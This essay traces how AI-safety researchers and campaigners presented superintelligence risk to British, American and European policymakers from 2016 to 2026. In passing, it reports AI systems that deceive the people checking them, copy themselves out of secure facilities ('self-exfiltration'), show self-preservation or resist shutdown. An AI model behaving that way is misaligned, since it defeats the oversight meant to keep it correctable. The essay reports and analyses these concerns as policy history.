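MIRI asked the White House to fund research and avoid broad regulation, and officials agreed with both requests in a report published in October 2016. But the report only made recommendations, and the administration left office three months later. It was also easy for officials to agree, because the White House had listed control of AI as a topic before MIRI wrote, and few companies wanted regulation.

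Britain eventually did something close to what MIRI had asked for. In a Lords debate in January 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd described a £15 million fund for alignment research (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She said existing regulators would continue to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and she announced no new law. By then MIRI no longer opposed broad regulation.

Price wanted a permanent group under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, explicitly focused on the long term. The Commons committee recommended a permanent commission but did not credit him. It cited the joint submission from Oxford, Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which had proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, after the philosopher Mary Warnock's early-1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. Future Advocacy, a campaign group, had made the same suggestion. Nesta, an innovation foundation,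 had called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the committee's inquiry opened.

The membership the MPs proposed also resembles advice from the Future of Humanity Institute. The Oxford Martin School says the institute wanted a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, and representatives of industry and government ministries. The MPs added lawyers, natural scientists and members of the public. But they gave the commission a general remit over the "social, ethical and legal implications" of AI, without the long-term focus that was Price's main reason for wanting a commission.

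The government set up the AI Council in 2019 instead of building the commission in that form. The council met quarterly and came out of an industrial policy deal worth nearly £1 billion. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the Lords committee in 2018, later told the House that his committee had also recommended the Warnock approach. "Sadly it has not been followed," he said (Clement-Jones, 2026, *Superintelligent AI*).

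The request came up again a few days later, in February 2026, when Lord Tarassenko asked for a commission or working group on progress towards "general-purpose superintelligent AI", convened by the Alan Turing Institute and the government's AI Security Institute (Hansard, 2026). The MPs had also wanted to base theirs at the Turing, almost ten years earlier. In his reply to Lord Tarassenko, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the minister pointed to the AI Security Institute.

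**Brockman's request for measurement.** Greg Brockman asked the Senate in November 2016, and the House in 2018, to have the government measure AI progress. The White House had already been thinking about this before he first testified. Its October report discussed expert surveys, patent and publication trends, and forecasting tournaments in which people win money for accurate predictions. Officials had also asked researchers at their workshops how the government would recognise that general AI was getting closer, and grouped the answers into three kinds of milestone:

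- One system handles a much wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the housework a person can do.
- One method replaces the separate methods that different applications had needed.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem, most often *transfer learning*, where a system applies what it learned in one area to a new one.

Large language models made substantial progress towards the second and third items on the list within about six years. The list was therefore useful, provided someone in government was tracking progress on those items.

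The 2021 British strategy promised "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI". Researchers connected with CSER had asked the European Commission for such monitoring the month before. In January 2026, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. The institute was also coordinating an international network for measuring advanced AI, whose members included the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. Brockman had wanted measurement to lead to this kind of coordination, so his request came closest of the three to being fulfilled. No official text considered here connects the result with him.

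### The European law and the American framework

The EU's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models that was missing from the Commission's 2021 draft. Every provider of such a model has some duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

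These duties resemble what safety researchers had asked for between 2020 and 2022. The definition of systemic risk refers to harm that spreads along the chain of companies using a model, the subject of the Future of Life Institute's main argument. European legislators also included the control problem, though only in the law's explanatory preamble, which lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible dangers.

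The timing gives a slight indication of how much the researchers influenced these rules. Member states were already negotiating duties for general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the researchers' early arguments may well have mattered there. Negotiators did not settle on the group of models that would face stricter duties until late 2023, when the importance of general-purpose AI was clear without the researchers' submissions.

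In its voluntary risk framework, published in January 2023, NIST advised that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks. This strong advice partly met what Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had requested after the subject disappeared from the first draft. But NIST did not list alignment among its characteristics of trustworthy AI, either under that name or as "Specification", the alternative they had offered. When it covered generative AI in 2024, it did not give misalignment its own category, although MIRI had asked for one.

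### How good is the evidence of influence?

British universities receive public research money partly on the basis of case studies showing how their work affected the world, so they have every reason to present their influence as strongly as they can. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study on CSER, claims "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020. The supporting document is a copy of the advice that CSER sent. It proves that the researchers gave advice, but showing that anyone used it would have required a letter from a Commission official or a matching passage in the White Paper. Belfield and colleagues sent their response in June 2020, four months after the White Paper, so it could have influenced only what followed.

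Cambridge claims only that peers in the House of Lords cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which they did. The case study also credits CSER with inspiring a Finnish government report that had "existential risk" in its title, based on a statement from a professor of international relations. Surprisingly, Cambridge doesn't claim credit for the Commons committee's recommendation of a commission, even though CSER had signed the submission that the MPs cited for it. Perhaps the assessors would have seen little value in a recommendation that the government never carried out.

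CSER's most convincing claim to influence concerns the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which hosted Bostrom's talk on long-term AI risk. CSER researchers helped create the group and ran its secretariat in the first year. The group's coordinator said that it "would not exist" without their research. The researchers had influence here because they helped build a forum where politicians would ask about the long term, and then spoke at it.

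Even in an honest case study, it is hard to tell who influenced a government when many people asked for the same thing. In the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a minister told Clement-Jones that the AI Council's recommendations echoed his committee's message. If the government had acted on it, the council, the peers and all their witnesses could each have claimed the credit.

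| Possible link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Joint submission and the Commons plan for a commission | The MPs cite it, with Future Advocacy and Nesta | Documented, shared credit |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and the Lords report | Footnote on fake emails | Documented citation |
| CSER and the parliamentary group on future generations | CSER ran the secretariat; coordinator's statement | Documented |
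| MIRI and the White House's support for long-term research | Same recommendation, one MIRI paper cited | Plausible |
| Safety researchers and the AGI sentence in the British strategy | Shared vocabulary | Plausible |
| Future of Life Institute and the AI Act's general-purpose rules | Similar argument, made before ChatGPT | Plausible |
| CSER and the European White Paper | CSER's own advice | Claimed, not shown |
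| Brockman and government testing of AI | Same idea, years apart | Weak |

### After ChatGPT

The largest official response came in 2023, after the period covered here, when Britain created what is now the AI Security Institute. By then, millions of people had used ChatGPT, and leading AI scientists and executives had publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Earlier submissions may have provided some of the institute's ideas, such as independent testing, but the government had known of most of those ideas since at least 2020 without creating an institute to apply them.

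The institute uses language that few witnesses had been willing to use. According to Hansard (2026), a peer in the January 2026 debate quoted the institute's warning that unintended behaviour could, at worst, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Parliament had not moved steadily towards this view. UKAuthority's *Lords urge government to be less cautious about AI* reports that in 2024 another Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policy makers from more immediate issues.

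Clement-Jones changed his position more than most. His committee had found the real risks mundane, but in 2026 he told the Lords that superintelligence was a universal threat, like the loss of the ozone layer. He supported a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed on how to do so safely. He mentioned an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected in 2025, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning about signs of self-preservation in recent systems. He explained the control problem, which he attributed to Russell, but did not mention any of the evidence his committee had received in 2017.

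## Did the adaptation build credibility or dilute the message?

Both sides could cite Lord Clement-Jones's change of mind as evidence. Defenders of the cautious submissions can say that years of sober contact with researchers made him willing to listen. Critics who think the researchers diluted their message can answer that Nick Bostrom appeared before him in 2017 and began by talking about brain research and better search results.

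Motives matter here. Leaving out a claim because you doubt it is different from leaving it out because you expect people to laugh.

### Why researchers held back

Andrew Critch gave the most direct explanation when he wrote to the White House in 2016 that alarming the public would make experts defensive. Most of the other stated reasons concern related decisions, such as whether to campaign or ask for laws, so applying them to the wording of a submission takes some guesswork.

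The best evidence on embarrassment comes from a question-and-answer session on the effective altruism movement's forum on 12 October 2016, the day the White House and the Commons committee published their reports. A reader asked whether public intellectuals agreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in private but avoided mentioning it. MIRI (2016) staff replied that several AI researchers, some "quite prominent", had largely agreed with the safety concerns for some time but had felt uncomfortable expressing them until very recently. This evidence is second-hand and concerns scientists generally, not witnesses. But if prominent computer scientists were uncomfortable raising the subject, a young research fellow testifying to a parliamentary committee may well have been too.

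Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had to consider tabloid coverage. Sandberg collects headlines about the institute, including one about boffins who would save the world from the "AI apocalypse" and another about Skynet and nuclear weapons. He says the institute often worried about getting too much coverage because it took up time and spread misunderstandings. Bostrom wrote in a 2018 poem that the institute's unusual habits were "shielded from ridicule" at Oxford. Neither Sandberg nor Bostrom says that ridicule changed what anyone told Parliament.

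Uncertainty was a more respectable reason, and the researchers were sincere about it. But they were gloomier among themselves than their submissions suggest. In one answer on the forum, a MIRI staff member, apparently Nate Soares since he refers to his own session the year before, guessed that humanity had "a fairly low probability of success" with AI risk, "with wide error bars". Less than three months earlier, Soares had written to the White House about "numerous promising avenues" for research. The two statements are compatible, but an official who read only the submission would not have known how pessimistic its author was.

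In another answer, a MIRI researcher agreed that there was more than a 10% chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, within 20 years. Soares had given the White House no dates. Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid a confident forecast but a weaker reason to give no estimate, because Owen Cotton-Barratt had shown in May that a witness could give MPs the numbers along with the reasons to doubt them.

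Many people also thought it was too early to involve governments. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that most people working on AI safety considered only research useful and thought that even outreach to elites should wait. He had asked why, and the answers he got were mostly practical:

- Nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, so there was little to ask a government for.
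- Regulation might restrain careful developers and leave the field to careless ones.
- Almost all of the problems lay in the future, so working on them was like working on climate change in 1900.

Freitas-Groff was only partly persuaded. He thought governments could already encourage the main developers to coordinate, and that arrangements made early might help later. Still, these answers fit what researchers requested in 2016, which was research money and no broad regulation. MIRI staff also said on the forum that a law requiring every AGI to be built in a certain way did not seem feasible. They therefore told insiders and officials much the same thing about regulation, and the difference lay in how bad they thought the situation was.

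The White House submissions left out the argument that the first superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. Fear of starting a race would have been a sensible reason to omit it, because a government that heard the argument might decide to build superintelligence first. Researchers at FHI had modelled how a winner-takes-all contest could push developers to favour haste over safety. But this motive is inferred, since no researcher seems to have given it as a reason, and Soares and Richard Mallah openly warned the White House about races.

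The questions officials asked seem to explain much of what researchers wrote, but this pattern comes from a small number of documents. The idea that researchers were keeping to a committee's remit is also an inference about their motives, because witnesses seldom explain what they left out.

### The case that caution earned a hearing

In 2016 most of the respectable opinion that officials heard was against the researchers. A researcher at an institute few officials had heard of would have been contradicting the field's main scientific society by writing that AI might kill everyone. By asking for work on shutdown and oversight, the researchers got both governments to endorse research on the control problem without first winning the argument about extinction.

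Caution probably helped credibility most among scientists, and through them among officials. MIRI staff said on the forum that attitudes in the field were changing, and that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had perhaps marked the turning point. The paper set Bostrom's book aside and used a cleaning robot as its example. If MIRI was right, a paper that left out the alarming part of the argument made it easier for scientists to admit they were worried.

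Later campaigners relied heavily on those scientists. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares advises people who meet a dismissive listener to ask what the listener knows that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most-cited researchers in the field do not. Nobody could have asked that in 2016, and the cautious papers may have helped to build the authority that plain speakers used in 2025. It is hard to say how much they helped, since the scientists may have changed their minds simply because AI got so much better.

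Researchers also had to decide what to ask officials for. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) describes her work for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. A parliamentarian stopped her halfway through a briefing and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Researchers in 2016 had no good answer beyond funding their own field. A frightened official with nothing to do might have lost interest or decided to build superintelligence before China did.

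The weakness of this defence is that hardly anybody tested the alternative, which was to speak plainly. Huw Price came closest in 2016, and the MPs cited him respectfully. White House officials themselves wrote "extinct at worst" in a government report, so the idea was evidently not too embarrassing to print. They then set the idea aside, but after reading submissions whose authors had not argued for it.

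People who know politics well can also be wrong about what politicians will accept. When ControlAI showed its campaign statement to some staffers and MPs, they all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. Before acting on discouraging feedback, she now asks how many people it came from. The researchers of 2016 were probably relying on a small sample too, though their listeners had never used ChatGPT.

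### The case that it hid the main claim

Soares argues in the MIRI essay that cautious talk about AI danger is useless at best, because it draws no attention to the real problem. At worst, he says, it does harm, because listeners notice that something is off when people who believe everyone is going to die ask for an annual report.

Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include rules with real force. A friend who helped write the bill concluded that this advice was wrong, because even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that the mild version had not made its purpose clear. He points to politicians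 like Senator Ted Cruz, who talked about AI as if it were an ordinary growing industry and about regulation as a handicap in the race with China.

Soares admits that each of them found support for what he already believed, so the episode could not show which of them was right. His friend later said that the favourable response to Soares's new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was "slightly breaking" their picture of what politicians would accept. But the friend was still not sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder, because they had seen courage work in 2025 and it might not have worked in 2023.

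The argument about mild requests applies even better to 2016 than to SB 1047. A sensible official who was asked for research and no broad regulation could have inferred that the danger was interesting but not urgent, which is roughly what the White House concluded. President Obama expected future generations to see general AI coming in time, which would not have reassured anyone who understood the treacherous turn.

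Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought, but the boldest of them said only that future AI might help Iran to make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years. This is one anecdote, and Soares can't share the details, but it illustrates a drawback that defenders of caution rarely consider. Experts who hold back may bore a politician who is already more worried than they dare to sound.

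Soares signed MIRI's White House submission, one of the cautious documents at issue, but the essay doesn't mention that he did. He may have changed his mind, or he may think circumstances in 2016 were different.

The charge of dilution is fair about severity. Bostrom had published the view that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and Soares seems to have thought humanity would probably fail, but neither told the White House so. Officials therefore had no chance to consider these views, even if only to discount them. The charge is unfair if it means that the researchers of 2016 were hiding a wish for strict laws, because MIRI's staff dismissed such a law on their own movement's forum.

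### Do present and future risks share the same causes?

Several researchers in Cambridge and elsewhere thought the dispute exaggerated the difference between current and future AI problems. In their view, an official who tries to fix biased or unreliable software is already working on the control problem, and a witness who talks about such software is hiding very little.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021) makes the most practical version of the case. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI when she wrote it, and Maas worked on several of the Cambridge submissions. They were taking up a 2019 call by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to bridge near-term and long-term concerns. Cave is the witness who compared AI with the steam engine for the Lords, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential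 Risk.

Stix and Maas expect many present effects of AI, such as surveillance, job losses and military use, to become more disruptive as the technology improves. They also think present problems can leave a society more turbulent and so less able to cope with dangerous systems later. They cite researchers who believe that AI well below human level might already be able to cause a catastrophe. If those researchers are right, people usually draw the line between near-term and long-term risk in the wrong place.

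According to Stix and Maas, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that people who say "near-term" and "long-term" are mixing up four separate questions: how capable the AI systems are, how soon their impacts will come, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. Each answer falls on a spectrum, so a researcher can worry about an extreme harm from quite a simple system, or a mild harm from a very advanced one.

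The superintelligence argument depends on both very capable systems and extreme harm, but the evidence given to officials seldom combined them. Soares wrote to the White House about very capable systems but did not go as far as describing extreme harm. The Cambridge researchers who wrote to the Lords about extreme risks in 2021 defined extinction but did not mention AI that surpasses people. The Centre for the Governance of AI used the example of a terrible accident at a nuclear plant, which involved extreme harm but ordinary AI.

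Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate through what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy while still disagreeing about why it is right. Stix and Maas recommend this when nobody is likely to settle the underlying question soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights worked this way. An AI incident database is a good candidate for such an agreement, because someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about superintelligence can both want one.

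Stix and Maas draw on three historical examples. They suggest that nanotechnology researchers lost influence in 2003, when a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting the missiles. The third example is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where biologists met over fears about altering life and creating new infections. Stix and Maas credit the conference's influence partly to the participants' commitment to "forthright" public discussion, which supports speaking plainly more than it supports leaving things out.

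The parties to an incompletely theorized agreement know that they disagree and choose to set the disagreement aside. An official who supports an incident database without having heard of the control problem hasn't made that choice, which limits how far the proposal applies here. When money is short or a company objects, he will judge the database by the reasons he knows, and those may not be strong enough to save it.

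Testing and incident reports are useful whether or not superintelligence is coming, but a ban on building it makes sense only to someone who accepts most of the argument about its dangers. Researchers who wanted only policies like testing and reporting lost little by being discreet about superintelligence. If they expected to need stronger measures later, someone would have to explain to officials why those were necessary.

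Stix and Maas leave open whether the faults people see in today's systems are small examples of the difficulties to come, or whether it is a mistake to extrapolate from them. The claim that little was hidden depends on the answer. A robot that breaks a vase illustrates a badly chosen goal, but it doesn't show an official what a machine might do to avoid correction.

### The objection from AI ethics

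Many scholars who study bias, surveillance and labour think that researchers told officials too much about superintelligence. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made this argument in the *New York Times* in June 2016, the month the White House asked for comments. She called fears of superintelligence a distraction from discrimination by systems that police forces, employers and courts were already using. Others add that company executives can sound responsible by talking about distant dangers to humanity, and so avoid questions about their current products.

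Attention is scarce. García Martínez says that British parliamentarians typically have two to five staff and have to cover every subject that comes through Parliament. A committee that spends an hour on superintelligence has an hour less for, say, facial recognition. Bostrom's letter to the White House also lends some support to the charge that long-term arguments give cover to companies that oppose regulation. He argued only against rules based on long-term concerns, but a company that wanted no rules at all could have quoted him.

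Joanna Bryson, the Bath computer scientist who spoke alongside Bostrom at the parliamentary group on future generations, disputed the argument itself. She did not accept that rapid progress at the game of Go was a sign of explosive progress to come. She wrote afterwards that improvement at Go had been linear, and that people were surprised only because they ignored it until a program passed the human level. She also did not expect anyone to combine every human skill in one system and give it an ape's motives. Bostrom would reply that his argument never needed an ape's motives, since almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself.

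Bryson was angrier about how Bostrom described the history of AI safety. By her account, he told the meeting that people had taken it seriously for about five years, with a few groups at places such as Oxford and Berkeley. She called this false and said it "drives me insane". Engineers had worked on safety-critical software for decades, and her own doctorate, defended in 2001, was on engineering human-like AI systems. If Bostrom did say this, it was a poor way to gain credibility with the people whose help he needed. Bryson also told the meeting that AI was already producing "existential" threats, "like the break up of the EU and NATO".

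The charge that superintelligence distracted officials from other risks is hard to sustain for the years before 2023. The Lords committee considered superintelligence and chose to focus on mundane risks, and the White House said its policies would be much the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. Many of the adapted submissions were mostly about present harms, and researchers who worried about extinction spent 2020 and 2021 asking the European Commission for audits and independent tests. Critics of dilution complain that these documents contained too little about superintelligence, which makes it unlikely that the same documents crowded out other concerns.

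Companies may have been the stronger competitors for attention. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) gives figures for ministers' meetings about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Google and DeepMind had 37 of these meetings at Britain's technology department, while everyone from outside industry combined had 28. The figures come from supporters of ControlAI, who say the data is incomplete, and they don't cover the period before 2023. But they suggest that ethicists and safety researchers were arguing over a small share of ministers' time.

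The objection still has some force when it comes to money and careers. Money spent on alignment research can't also pay for research on discrimination, and nobody seems to have measured how much one field lost to the other.

### Michael Cohen in front of the same committee

On 25 January 2023 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had heard Cotton-Barratt in 2016, held the first public session of a new inquiry into the governance of AI. The first witnesses were Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there. Graham Stringer, who had asked about Skynet in 2016, asked Osborne "whether we should be frightened of it or not".

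According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Osborne began cautiously, saying that AI was still very far from human-level intelligence and that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster. He recommended governing each application on its merits. But when Dawn Butler asked about bias, he gave the MPs a memorable account of the control problem. In Paris in 1908, he said, a dog got a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine, and then a second steak for pulling out another. People eventually found that the dog was pushing children in. He said AI would pursue the goals we give it just as ruthlessly, "even if they are not actually the goals that we meant".

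When the chair, Greg Clark, asked Cohen about the benefits of AI, Cohen said very good imitations of people could make the economy grow unfathomably. He added that this was "very close to a problem" and offered to explain. Clark said they would come to that later.

Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI carried a risk of a different class, that "it could kill everyone". Cohen also used the example of a dog that learns to earn treats and then finds the treat cupboard. The Independent quoted the warning and said the researchers had advised regulating AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Although Cohen had stated the risk plainly, the newspaper's picture showed a demonstration by the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which opposes autonomous weapons.

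The committee did not dismiss him as a crank. In 2016 it had given superintelligence a short paragraph. Its interim report, published on 31 August 2023, set out twelve challenges for the governance of AI, including the existential challenge that Cozier (2023) put in the headline of *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*.

More cautious researchers also wrote to this inquiry. Whittlestone, by then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, co-wrote a submission about "extreme risks from AI", according to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*. She suggested that Britain might need more anticipatory regulation that cut across sectors. The MPs therefore received both a blunt warning and a measured one, and there is no evidence of which did more to get the existential challenge into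 the report. The two may have worked best together, with Cohen explaining why the risk mattered and Whittlestone offering something a government could do.

Cohen may not deserve all the credit for changing the committee's mind, because much else happened that year. The inquiry opened in October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. At the first hearing, Clark began by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had written for the committee, which he said bore an uncanny resemblance to the committee's own. Between that hearing and the report, leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies publicly warned about extinction.

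### MIRI in 2024 and 2025

MIRI became blunt gradually. In April 2024, it answered questions from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for how US agencies buy AI. MIRI (2024) wrote of "catastrophic and societal-scale risks" from systems that approach and surpass human abilities, but did not mention extinction.

In other ways the 2024 filing was far more complete than the 2016 one. MIRI warned that a powerful system might produce outputs to deceive the people checking them, and that people are easily fooled into thinking they understand a machine's decisions. It described "self-exfiltration", in which an AI secretly copies itself out of a secure facility. It told the government not to use a powerful system unless somebody could show, in a principled way, how the system might cause large-scale harm and why the tests would reveal this. Soares had left the reasons to distrust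 tests out of the 2016 submission. An official who read the 2024 filing would still not have known that MIRI feared extinction, but would have known much better what to worry about when a supplier said its product had passed its tests.

Omitting the word "extinction" is different from omitting the argument about tests, because the word conveys the stakes, while the argument affects what a buyer should do.

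By 2025 MIRI was telling the US government, in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, that AI poses existential risks to humanity. In the summary, MIRI still adapted its argument for officials. It recommended keeping America's technological lead as well as coordinating with China, and said its recommendations would improve policy whatever the reader thought about the risk of extinction. This made them easier to accept, but it also meant that an official could adopt all of them and ignore MIRI's reason for making them, much as the White House had in 2016.

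### What the campaigners' numbers show

Soares cites the response to his book as evidence that people will listen to blunt talk. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through distant personal connections responded well. In the MIRI essay, he also reports the failures. Few of the celebrities they wrote to replied, and most people working in AI declined to comment. Most elected officials, the audience that matters most for this dispute, also declined. Some praised the book privately, but no member of Congress had endorsed it publicly.

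ControlAI's campaign in Britain is more useful because it asked politicians to sign a statement. The signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. They praise specialised AI, say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

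García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. By May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to lgonza. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. These politicians had all agreed to meet, so they were presumably more open to the subject of superintelligence than the rest.

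The authors of that analysis belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they say so. They compared the campaign with eight others. Here are three of them, with the monthly rate worked out from their figures:

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Per month | What politicians signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 | Statement on superintelligence and binding rules |
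| People's Pledge, from 2011 | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 3.7 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, from 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | Parliamentary motion for a climate law |

This is impressive for about three full-time staff working on a strange new subject, but it is less clearly a record than claimed. The claimed rate is measured from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began in September. Counting from September gives about 6.3 a month, which is below the rate of the People's Pledge. The Big Ask was faster on any count, although it had many more staff and asked MPs for a smaller commitment.

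The comparison shows that ControlAI did well relative to campaigns on climate and Europe, but it doesn't address the dispute about adaptation either. Nobody seems to have tested whether bluntness helped by offering the blunt statement to one group of politicians and a softer one, about AI accidents for example, to a similar group. The softer statement might have drawn 250 signatures, but the signers might all have forgotten it a month later.

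ControlAI also adapted its message, quite skilfully. Its statement attributes the extinction warning to eminent people, so a politician can sign without personally predicting extinction, and it asked for something the government had already promised. ControlAI's actual goal is a prohibition on superintelligence, which García Martínez says the campaign turned to once parliamentarians understood the issue better. Unlike most of the 2016 submissions, the campaign mentioned extinction from the start, and it made its larger request within about a year.

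García Martínez credits more than plain speech. She mentions faked sexual images, which made politicians doubt existing law, and the visibility of AI in daily life. She also says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues. If success depends that much on who has already signed, the same message could fail in one year and succeed in another.

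### Politicians who now use the word

By 2026 British politicians were using the word "superintelligence", which most witnesses had avoided ten years before. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 lawmakers wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, in a campaign led by the Labour peer Luciana Berger. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In March a cross-party group of MPs led by Sobel had tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

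A politician can use the word "superintelligence" without understanding the argument. Fortune treated artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as the same thing. "A threat to national security" could mean a machine that nobody controls or one that China controls, and the two call for almost opposite policies. Someone who feared only China might well want Britain or America to build superintelligence faster. Researchers who softened their language in 2016 risked officials missing the point, and campaigners who put the word on a petition still face that risk.

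This later evidence can't settle whether the earlier caution was wise, because AI systems changed along with the way people talked about the risk. Someone who stated the same conclusion plainly in 2016 would have had almost none of today's examples to support it. That year, Soares had to explain a misaligned machine by comparing it to taxpayers who find loopholes. García Martínez can now tell a parliamentarian about existing AI systems that deceive their users or resist being shut down, and the parliamentarian is usually surprised to learn that no engineer programmed them to.

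### What the answer depends on

The answer depends largely on whether officials in 2016 would have listened to plain speech. The best reason to think some would have is that Stringer asked much the same question in 2016 and 2023. In 2016 a panel of senior scientists told him that nobody in the room need worry in their lifetime, and the one witness who studied the subject professionally did not bring up Stringer's question when his turn came. Stringer was apparently ready for a serious answer. But he was only one member of a committee that was also enjoying *Star Trek* references, and a serious answer would have put a research fellow at odds with the Royal Society's representative. Plain speech would probably have won over a few officials and lost others, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

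A cautious message does less damage if someone later adds what it left out, and some researchers did. Anthony Aguirre, who asked the White House for research money in 2016, later testified in a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, along with a witness from MIRI, according to ControlAI. Maas made a submission that left out AGI, then about seven weeks later made one that listed it among the causes of human extinction. But the fuller message usually went to different people, and officials who changed jobs before hearing it were left with a weaker argument. The Obama administration left office three months after publishing its report, and Nicola Blackwood had stopped chairing the Commons committee before its report came out.

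It is uncertain whether the missing part would have changed what governments did, though it might have changed their priorities. A government that understood why a dangerous machine could pass its tests had a reason to start building its own testing expertise in 2016, and Britain began in earnest only in 2023. But a government can understand the argument and still not act on it. Soares notes that J.D. Vance, the US vice president, had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI escapes human control, when an interviewer asked whether America could pause if something similar began to happen. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In Britain, the Commons had still not considered the shutdown amendment by early May 2026, and bills like Sobel's very rarely become law.
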